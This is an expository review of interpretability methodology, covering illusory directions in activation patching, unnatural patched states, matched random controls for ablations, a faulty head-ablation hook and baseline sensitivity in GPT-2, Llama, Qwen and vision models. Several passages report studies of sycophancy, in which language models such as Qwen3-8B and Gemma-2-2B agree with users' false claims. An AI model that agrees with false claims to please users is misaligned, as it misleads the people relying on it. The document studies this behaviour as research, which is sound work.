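Suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second affects the output but is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction *causally disconnected* and the second's *dormant*. Patching either number alone has no effect, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is the same on every prompt.

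Now patch along their diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, from (1, 0) into (−1, 0):

1. The source state extends 1/√2 along v and the other state −1/√2, a difference of √2.
2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value it never takes in the unaltered network, and the output changes. Patching from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) gives (0, −1) and moves the output the opposite way, as it would if the diagonal carried the feature. Replacing the whole state would not have changed the output.

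Many directions in an MLP layer's neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity are causally disconnected, though activity along them can still track a feature.

### An idle MLP layer in the IOI task

To solve the IOI task, GPT-2 small uses a signal that amounts to "ignore the first name" or "ignore the second name". Makelov and colleagues looked for this signal with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that produces a chosen output when patched. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the two names. If the patch flips the signal, the model should give the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

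At the last token, they searched the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that the two names have equal logits.

| What they patched | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: answers flipped |
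|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction, which cannot influence the output, reduced the direction's effect by 71%. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, although its disconnected part is defined only approximately, as whatever does not affect where the three main name movers attend.

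The test sentences had new names and templates, so the MLP direction was not simply overfitted to the training examples. Makelov and colleagues also considered whether the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. To test whether the layer's learned weights mattered, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This had an even larger effect than the original direction, which suggests that the direction exists because of where the layer sits in the network rather than what the layer learned.

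They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This may explain why ROME edits succeed in layers that causal tracing does not pick out. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the maximum possible increase. An edit can therefore work by activating an unused pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

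### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, argue that the test for an illusion also rejects genuine directions.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, but patching along the diagonal of the first two has the same effect. Wu and colleagues took the third direction, (0, 0, 1), and removed the part that the output ignores, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the original direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the reduced direction raises it to only 1.8, which is 20% of the original change.

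That 20% depends on leaving the reduced vector at its shorter length of about 0.45, whereas the original code rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling makes the problem worse, but in this network it restores the full output of 5. The supposedly illusory diagonal then passes the test too, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does, so neither version of the test correctly separates the two in this network. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output depends on up to 768 dimensions, so different directions can reduce to different ones.

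Wu and colleagues also consider the IOI evidence weak. They read a 4.2% rate of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure, and they note that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference falls by about 50%. However, such near-ties are rare in this dataset. The average logit difference is about 3.3, and reducing it by 46.7% lowers the odds for the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components normally share the signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

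The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. The experiment still shows that such directions exist, but not that a search over many facts would find them.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they flipped about 70% of answers by patching a direction in the residual stream and 4% by patching one in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups disagree about what to call an effect like the MLP's. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", since natural activity often varies in directions that later layers ignore.

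Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels depend on treating heads and MLPs as separate units. In the toy network, rotating the coordinates turns the illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. But the whole-layer patch and the random weights are both evidence against the claim that GPT-2 small uses this MLP direction to solve the IOI task, though not against the weaker claim that a researcher can influence the answer by intervening on it.

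### How mixing natural states produces unnatural ones

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied unnatural states more generally. Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of a state at the right edge, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of a state at the top edge, (0, r), gives (r, r). This point is √2 r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge.

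They also proved that the only convex regions (those without dents or holes) that avoid this problem are boxes aligned with the coordinates. In any other convex region, some pair of natural states produces a mixture outside it. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. If the states cover the disc evenly and a researcher mixes random pairs, only about 9.5% of the mixtures fall outside it.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models:

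- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average states of two conditions. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds a state from a small number of learned features. They compared rebuilt states with the originals in the same model.
- *Boundless DAS* learns how many dimensions to patch as well as which ones. They used an existing experiment on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

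Grant and colleagues measured the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure from natural states is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector u to h leaves the layer's output unchanged when Wu = 0. A departure is *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that is inactive in natural states, or if it sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

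Grant and colleagues built a small network in which patching a single direction activates an otherwise unused hidden unit. The network has four inputs and three hidden units, and it classifies a state as A if the hidden units sum to more than zero. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to either B state changes the classification to A, as intended. But for the first B state, the whole score comes from the third hidden unit, which is inactive on all four natural states.

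Whether a departure from natural activations does harm depends on the claim being tested. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, but its size normally varies with another feature. Replacing 4 with 1 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, yet the output stays the same. This doesn't affect the claim that the coordinate's sign determines the answer, but it could undermine a claim about how an intermediate layer represents the coordinate's size. A change can also alter what individual weights contribute to a layer's output without changing the total. Researchers may also create such a departure on purpose, to check that a direction has no effect.

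The diagonal patch in the two-dimensional example is likewise valid evidence that the state (0, 1) would change the output. It is misleading only when used as evidence of how the network processes the feature.

### Training interventions to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce departures by adding a term to the loss that DAS minimises. For each patch, they find natural states that already have the feature values that the patch should create. The target t is one such state or an average of several. If p is the patched state, the added loss is

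½‖p − t‖² − ½ cos(p, t)

where cos(p, t) is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. A weight sets how much this term counts relative to producing the right output.

In the Boundless DAS experiment, small weights reduced the distance from natural states without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues applied a version of the loss only to the causally relevant directions and dropped the output term. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on new classes. The runs used different training losses, so the correlation doesn't prove that distance itself caused the difference.

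The loss penalises harmless and pernicious departures alike, and even a smaller departure can activate a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples with the right feature values. The language-model dataset had few, so Grant and colleagues had to generate them.

An average can also be a poor target. In their small network, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This state sets all three hidden units to zero, so the network does not classify it as A.

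### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

In the IOI results, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* how a part can have a larger effect than the whole and why training tends to find such parts.

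Let Δ be the source state minus the state it replaces, and let w be the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

e(d) ≈ (w·d)(d·Δ)

Adding up this effect over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

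In the two-dimensional example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1). Patching along one diagonal has an effect of 1, patching along the perpendicular diagonal has an effect of −1, and patching the whole state has no effect. The negative effect comes only from undoing the change that the first diagonal introduces in the dormant coordinate, not from a separate mechanism that opposes the feature.

If the output responds to the same direction on every prompt, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole state, is

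½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the state. At 0° the ratio is 1, and at 60° it is 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

Standard DAS rewards any increase in the probability of the desired answer, so training still favors a larger effect after the patch has matched the effect of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz used *whole-state patching* as the comparison because it involves no training. They began with the last state before the output, where replacing the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. They tested 1,168 combinations of model and task, using 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

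| Training objective for DAS at the last state | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the desired answer as probable as possible | Larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases; median for each model between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect |
| Match the effect of replacing the prompt | Median distance from that effect of 3.0% |

Both objectives started from the same random directions, so the objective accounts for most of the excess. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess, because a learned direction can push the output too far on every prompt.

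Earlier in the network, standard DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six smaller models. For example, at the verb of a movie review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire review, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. DAS also had an effect at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the prompt's total effect.

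Much of the excess passed through attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the total excess fell by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect. A learned direction can apparently make later heads give substantial weight to a word that would otherwise get little.

Changing the objective also removed most of the excess at these earlier sites, but only when the target was the whole-state effect at the same site. The two effects agree partly because DAS was optimized to match them. This shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the network uses the resulting direction.

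These findings affect how researchers rank methods. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, scores methods by the size of their effects, and DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's code swaps two token positions, which affects 19 tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 published comparisons, while the other methods beat it in 76 of 600. DAS may still locate features better than those methods, but its higher score doesn't show this.

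An excess is not a reliable test for an illusion. In the toy network with three hidden numbers, the illusory diagonal has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing effect sizes would not reveal it. The residual-stream direction on the IOI task does show an excess, even though it passed the checks.

Whole-state patching can also overshoot. In Pythia-410m, replacing the whole state at two words of a review moved the output about 120% as far as changing the entire review did. The patched run combined states from two reviews, so even whole-state patching can create a mixture that neither review produces.

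### What a distance from natural activity can show

Grant and colleagues used several measures of distance besides the earth mover's distance. Each has its own blind spot.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | The set of altered states with a set of natural ones | Whether each state suits its own prompt |
| Distance to the nearest natural state | One altered state with its closest match | Whether the difference affects the output |
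| Local PCA distance | An altered state with a flat approximation to nearby natural states | Movement far along that flat surface |
| Estimated density | How common similar states are in the sample | Rare natural states that the sample doesn't include |

Spoofing can occur without unfamiliar activity. For example, shuffling natural states among prompts gives an earth mover's distance of zero, although many prompts now have the wrong state.

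Checking the length of the patched state or the size of the change is not enough either. The patched state (0, 1) has the same length as the natural states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and patching along a single direction never changes a state by more than the natural difference between the two prompts.

Distance also doesn't measure harm, because a small movement in a sensitive dormant direction can change the answer while a large one in a disconnected direction has no effect. A more informative test moves the altered state back to the natural region and checks whether the effect survives. In the small network of Grant and colleagues, this removes the false A classification. But it also moves the state to the average of the two A states, which the network doesn't classify as A either, so losing the effect doesn't prove there was a hidden pathway. Checking which hidden units became active gives more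 direct evidence, since one of those units is inactive on every natural state.

An intervention that behaves correctly on every test prompt may still have side effects in other contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context signal to their small network. Normally, this signal cannot produce a third answer, C, at values below 1. After the patch, the network still answers A when the signal is below 0.75, but it answers C above that. No measurement of the patched state alone would reveal this, because the state is the same in both contexts.

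## How much of an effect would any disturbance produce

An intervention can mislead even when it puts the network in a state that occurs in normal operation, because some parts of a network may be so sensitive that any change to them does damage, whatever they compute. Researchers check for this with a *matched control*, an intervention of the same kind and size applied to randomly chosen components or directions. Only the part of an effect that exceeds the control's can be credited to the component or direction under study.

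### A hook in the wrong place

A control is of little use if the intervention doesn't work as described. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program for zeroing heads in GPT-2 small and found that it did not ablate single heads.

Researchers usually alter a model's activity with a *hook*, a piece of code that runs when the model reaches a chosen point and can change the values there. In GPT-2 small, each attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads' outputs. The program's hook ran after this step, so it zeroed 64 values of the mixed output, at the positions the head's output had held before the mixing.

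Suppose two heads produce the numbers a and b, and the projection turns them into a + b and a − b. Zeroing the first head changes the projection's outputs to b and −b. Zeroing the first output instead leaves 0 and a − b, which still depends on both heads.

Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads with the faulty hook and with a correct one. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001, and again the top five heads did not overlap. The faulty hook raises no error and changes the model's output, so its results look like ordinary ablation results.

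Huang's tests catch the fault by inspecting the input to the projection. The correct hook zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers there and leaves the rest unchanged, while the faulty one leaves the whole input unchanged. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) describes a simpler kind of test, which checks that the patching code does not alter the output when, for example, it replaces a state with itself. The faulty hook would pass this test, because writing a value back unchanged does not change the output even in the wrong place.

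### Floors and ceilings

Huang's main task was copying. The model reads four random words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and should then produce the fourth. GPT-2 small did this correctly 99.5% of the time. On a second task, adding two numbers of up to 20, it scored 0.0%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of damage when the score before ablation is zero or close to 100%. No ablation can lower a score of zero (the *floor*). Near 100% (the *ceiling*), accuracy can register a large loss but not a moderate one, because it measures only whether the model ranks the right word first. If an ablation cuts that word's probability from 90% to 60%, the word still ranks first and accuracy stays the same.

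The natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, measured in *nats*, avoids both problems. It averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 nats on arithmetic, which are typical probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%, and it can fall further from either level.

A rate at its ceiling can still fall. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied sycophancy, here a model's agreement with a user's false claim. Qwen3-8B agreed on 100% of the test prompts. Replacing a selected set of heads with their means left the rate at 100%, while zeroing the same heads lowered it by 61 percentage points. Pandey attributes the lack of change under mean replacement to a ceiling that left no room for a decrease, but the zeroing result shows that the rate could fall. The ceiling could have hidden an increase, or a change too small to flip any answers.

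### Five selected heads and a thousand random sets

Huang split 200 copying examples in half, picked the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured those effects again on the second. Both measurements used the correct hook and log-probability as the metric. Three of the heads were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. Huang zeroed them one at a time and averaged the results.

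| Heads | Average loss on held-out examples (nats) | Middle 90% of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A loss of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third, and no random set caused as large a loss. The controls required no extra computation because Huang drew them from the 144 effects already measured. For the layer-matched sets, Huang excluded the selected heads and never drew a head twice, which matters when three of the five heads come from one layer.

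Still, this test is easy to pass. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost identical in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), and when a ranking is that stable, the top five will beat nearly any random five. The comparison shows that the selected heads matter more than most on new examples, but not that they have anything to do with copying.

Huang therefore measured the same heads on arithmetic. The effect there was about 0.273 nats, 0.139 less than on copying, so two thirds of the effect also appeared on a task that the model can't do. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011 nats between the tasks, and about 8% of them had a difference at least as large as the selected heads did (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, 0.492 of the 0.586 nats were specific to copying (p =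 0.001), so the test can detect specificity.

Huang used only zero ablation, which puts heads in an unnatural state, and acknowledges that he didn't try mean ablation. Comparing against random heads doesn't correct for this, because choosing the heads with the largest effects under zero ablation favours heads with large average outputs. Mean ablation would have shown how much of the 0.412 nats came from losing those averages.

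### The same change in shuffled order

Kousar and Zia built a stricter control for MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence and carry information from one to the next. The part they studied has six blocks of each type in the smallest version of the model. They replaced each block's output with its mean and measured the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images.

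If a block's output is x and its mean is m, mean ablation adds m − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in a shuffled order. For example, if the ablation adds (3, 0, −1, 0), the control might add (0, −1, 0, 3). Both changes have a length of √10 and enter at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer matches what the block computed. Kousar and Zia kept each shuffle fixed for all images and averaged the damage over ten shuffles.

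| Block | Type | Fall in accuracy, mean ablation (points) | Fall in accuracy, shuffled change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| L2B0 | Mamba | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| L2B1 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| L3B3 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Ablating L2B4 does more damage than ablating any other block, but a shuffled change there does at least as much, so the result mainly reflects how fragile the network is at that point rather than the block's importance. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the damage was 0.34 points for mean ablation and 0.35 for the shuffled change. The rankings of blocks by damage under the two interventions had a correlation of 0.83, and L3B3 was the only block where the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled change.

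Changing the baseline would not have revealed this. When Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its output on another, randomly chosen image, the blocks ranked in almost the same order as under mean ablation (rank correlation 0.96). A researcher who compared only those two baselines would have found the ranking robust and might have attributed it to what the blocks compute.

The near-equal averages can hide large differences in individual layers, because positive and negative differences cancel. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, mean ablation of the second layer caused a 9.7-point drop, compared with 5.4 for the shuffled change. In the first layer, the drops were 1.4 and 10.1 points. Yet the average difference over all 12 layers was only −0.11 points. Kousar and Zia therefore computed a *content share*, which is roughly the typical size of the difference between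 real and shuffled damage, ignoring its sign, divided by the typical size of the real damage. A share of 0 means that shuffled changes reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 means that the differences are as large as the damage. The share was 0.91 in DeiT-Small, 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision and 0.24 in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. By this measure, the damage depends on a block's content about as little in MambaVision as in Swin-T. MambaVision's blocks stand out mostly because removing any one of them does so little damage.

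DeiT-Small's first layer also shows that a control can be too harsh. Shuffling can put large values into channels that normally stay close to zero, which may disrupt the network more than the ablation does. To check this, Kousar and Zia instead flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which preserved the size of the change in each channel. In MambaVision, this gave nearly the same results as shuffling.

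The comparison between real and shuffled changes also depends on the metric. For L3B3, the real ablation reduced accuracy more, but the shuffled change reduced the log-probability of the right class more. Log-probability avoids floors and ceilings, but it also depends on the model's overall confidence. Kousar and Zia therefore looked at the rank of the right class among all 1,000, which doesn't change when every logit is rescaled by the same factor. By that measure, the real ablation and the shuffled change did nearly equal damage in every block of the smallest model.

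Larger effects survived the control when Kousar and Zia removed whole groups of blocks:

| Blocks removed together | Mean ablation (points) | Separate shuffle for each block (points) | One shuffle per stage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Shuffling each block separately is too weak a control. The changes to different blocks may point in similar directions and add up, and separate shuffles destroy that alignment. Using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage preserves it. With this control, 12.8 of the 20.6 points for the attention blocks still depend on what the blocks compute, as do 2.1 of the 3.9 points for the Mamba blocks. The result was weaker for pairs of neighbouring blocks, where aligned shuffles reproduced most of the extra damage from removing two blocks together.

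This doesn't show that attention matters more than Mamba in general, because the attention blocks come last in each stage of MambaVision and the effect of their type can't be separated from the effect of their position. For single blocks, real and shuffled damage matched closely on clean images and on images with altered contrast. But on blurred, noisy or JPEG-compressed images, they differed significantly in four or five of the 12 blocks. With added noise, for example, ablating L2B0 did 4.1 points more damage than the shuffled change.

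### Heads with equally large weights

Pandey argues that the same attention heads register a false statement whether a language model is judging the statement or agreeing with a user who believes it. Zeroing 13 such heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%. Pandey selected heads by how strongly their output differed between true and false claims, so the selection might simply have favoured heads that write a lot into the residual stream.

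To test this, Pandey compared the selected heads with random heads whose output weights had the same norm, or overall size, and with an equal number of random heads. The figures are changes in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing:

| Model | Selected heads | Heads with equal weight norms | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
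| Qwen3-8B | −1.64 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.47 | 2.98 | 0.73 |
| Phi-4 | 0.99 | −0.56 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.60 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The choice of control matters most in Mistral-7B, where the selected heads had 45 times the effect of the same number of random heads, but only about 1.5 times that of heads with equally large weights. Pandey concludes from the margins over weight-matched heads in all three models that the size of the weights does not cause the effect. This is convincing for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.3-70B, but the evidence from Mistral-7B is weak because the margin is only 0.15 and Pandey reports no range across random draws.

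Heads with equal output weights can also produce different changes when zeroed. Zeroing a head removes its current activity multiplied by those weights, so the change can be much larger for a very active head than for a less active one. Kousar and Zia used a stricter control by matching the removed vector itself. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with learned features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it reasons first. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, while removing random features that took out a vector of matched length had almost no effect.

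Pandey's study compared effects without matching heads by layer. A separate test accounted for layers, but it measured whether the two tasks share more of their top heads than expected by chance, not whether zeroing those heads does more damage than zeroing others in the same layers.

### Why one random draw is not enough

Random interventions can have large effects. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested sets of 100 attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They had selected the heads for attending to the relevant part of the image. In one test, they forced the heads to attend either to the region with the right answer or to a wrong region, and measured the difference in the right answer's probability. The difference was 0.17 for the best selected set, but ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 for random sets from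 the same layers. Comparison with a single random set could therefore have made the selected heads look excellent or useless, depending on which set was drawn. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set.

No selected set did better than its random sets in that test. But when Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image at all, two of the sets lowered the right answer's probability by 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 random sets for each had an average effect close to zero. Sets chosen to cause general damage, such as whole layers, had an effect of at most 0.025. The same heads can therefore fail a matched comparison under one intervention and pass it under another. The size of the random effects also matters within one family of models. In Kousar and Zia's results for the first block of Swin-T, real ablation appeared to do 1.65 points more damage than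 the control with a single shuffle, but only 0.32 points more with ten shuffles.

A random direction can also be a misleading baseline. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding one random direction to a model's activations lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. Using many random directions gives a fairer baseline, but in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the direction under study, so its effect can easily exceed theirs.

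*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compares easy and hard controls for a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. Two directions of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts, so each direction was scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, as measured by KL divergence. The sycophancy direction had an effect of 4.23, larger than that of any of 320 random directions. Another 320 directions were built from the same pairs of examples as the sycophancy direction, after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these had a larger effect than the original.

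All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with cosines above 0.80, so the swaps had not removed what the control was supposed to lack. A quarter of the 320 directions had cosines above 0.5. When a direction narrowly fails to beat such a control, the result is therefore hard to interpret. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared learned directions with random directions of equal length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions matched by KL divergence. The learned directions clearly outperformed all three.

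### What each kind of matching rules out

| Matched on | Explanation it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | Removing that many heads anywhere has this effect | Their layers and the size of their outputs |
| Layer | Removing any heads at that depth has this effect | The size of their outputs |
| Norm of the output weights | Large weights alone cause the effect | How active the heads are |
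| Size and place of the actual change | Any change that large at that point has this effect | How sensitive later layers are to its direction |
| Disturbance of unrelated predictions | A stronger general disturbance causes the effect | How strongly the change affects the prompts under study |

A researcher can rule out these explanations only by drawing enough controls to know how much their effects vary. Even a control matched in all these ways would not show that an effect is specific to one task. Showing that requires a second task, such as Huang's arithmetic. A matched control also would not show what a component computes. As Kousar and Zia point out, a direction to which later layers are unusually sensitive will also have a larger effect than a shuffled change of the same size.

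A matched control doesn't correct a poor baseline, because it is built from the same replacement values. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision on larger images and recomputed the mean activity for those images, real ablation did 0.23 points more damage on average than the shuffled change. The difference disappeared when they reused the means from smaller images.

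## When the pattern survives a change of baseline and when it disappears

A matched control can't show how a result would change under a different baseline. Several studies from 2026 checked this by repeating their ablations with other replacement values. Their main findings usually held, but effect sizes often changed several-fold, and some smaller comparisons in the same results reversed.

### Differences between groups of neurons and circuits

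Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. They replaced the activity of those neurons with values from a matched altered prompt and tested the model on the other tasks. They repeated this with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell below gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, first on tasks from the same domain and then on tasks from other domains.

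| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Ablation did more damage within a domain than across domains in all 12 cells, which supports the claim that the domains rely on different neurons. The size of the damage was much less consistent across ablation methods. Within a domain, counterfactual ablation did between 2.3 and 8.3 times as much damage as the other methods. The most damaged domain also changed, from formal reasoning under counterfactual and mean ablation to language under zero ablation.

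Han and colleagues explain that counterfactual values do more damage because they actively mislead the model. Neuron selection probably contributes too, because the researchers chose the neurons by estimating the effect of this same replacement. They didn't repeat the selection with the other baselines, so the check doesn't show whether those baselines would pick out the same neurons.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for other tasks. They studied six tasks in five models, with circuits made either of attention heads and MLP layers or of single neurons. Their *specificity gap* is the fall in a task's accuracy when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average fall when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. They used zero ablation first and then mean ablation. These are the gaps, in percentage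 points, for circuits found with EAP-IG:

| Model | Heads and MLPs, zero | Heads and MLPs, mean | Neurons, zero | Neurons, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B Instruct | 1.1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 2.9 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.7 | 26.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 0.4 | 43.5 | 44.1 |

Both baselines support the paper's conclusion that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks and circuits of heads and MLPs are not. The order of the five models by neuron gap is the same under both baselines, but their order by the small gaps for heads and MLPs changes. Qwen3-4B moves from first to last, while Llama-3.2-3B moves from last to first and its gap changes sign. With only 200 test examples per task, chance could account for differences of this size.

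Across all combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLPs and at 0.86 for neurons. The higher correlation is weaker evidence of robustness to the baseline than it seems, because the circuits of heads and MLPs in the Gemma models contain most of the 26 MLP layers, and removing that much of a network would probably ruin its performance whatever the replacement.

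### Layers that keep their rank while their costs change

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained language models that divide their work between two streams. The state stream stores the context, and the prediction stream reads it to predict the next token. Kim ablated each layer in turn, once with zero and once with the mean. The average rank correlation between the two sets of results ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across models and streams. The stream with the lowest correlation had only six layers, and with six layers, swapping two adjacent layers in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation to 0.94.

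Ablating with the mean instead of zero reduced the rise in loss in one model and enlarged it in another. In a model whose streams share weights, ablating the first state layer raised the loss by 3.45 nats with zero and 0.80 with the mean. In a 24-layer model with separate weights, the increases were 4.59 nats with zero and 8.33 with the mean.

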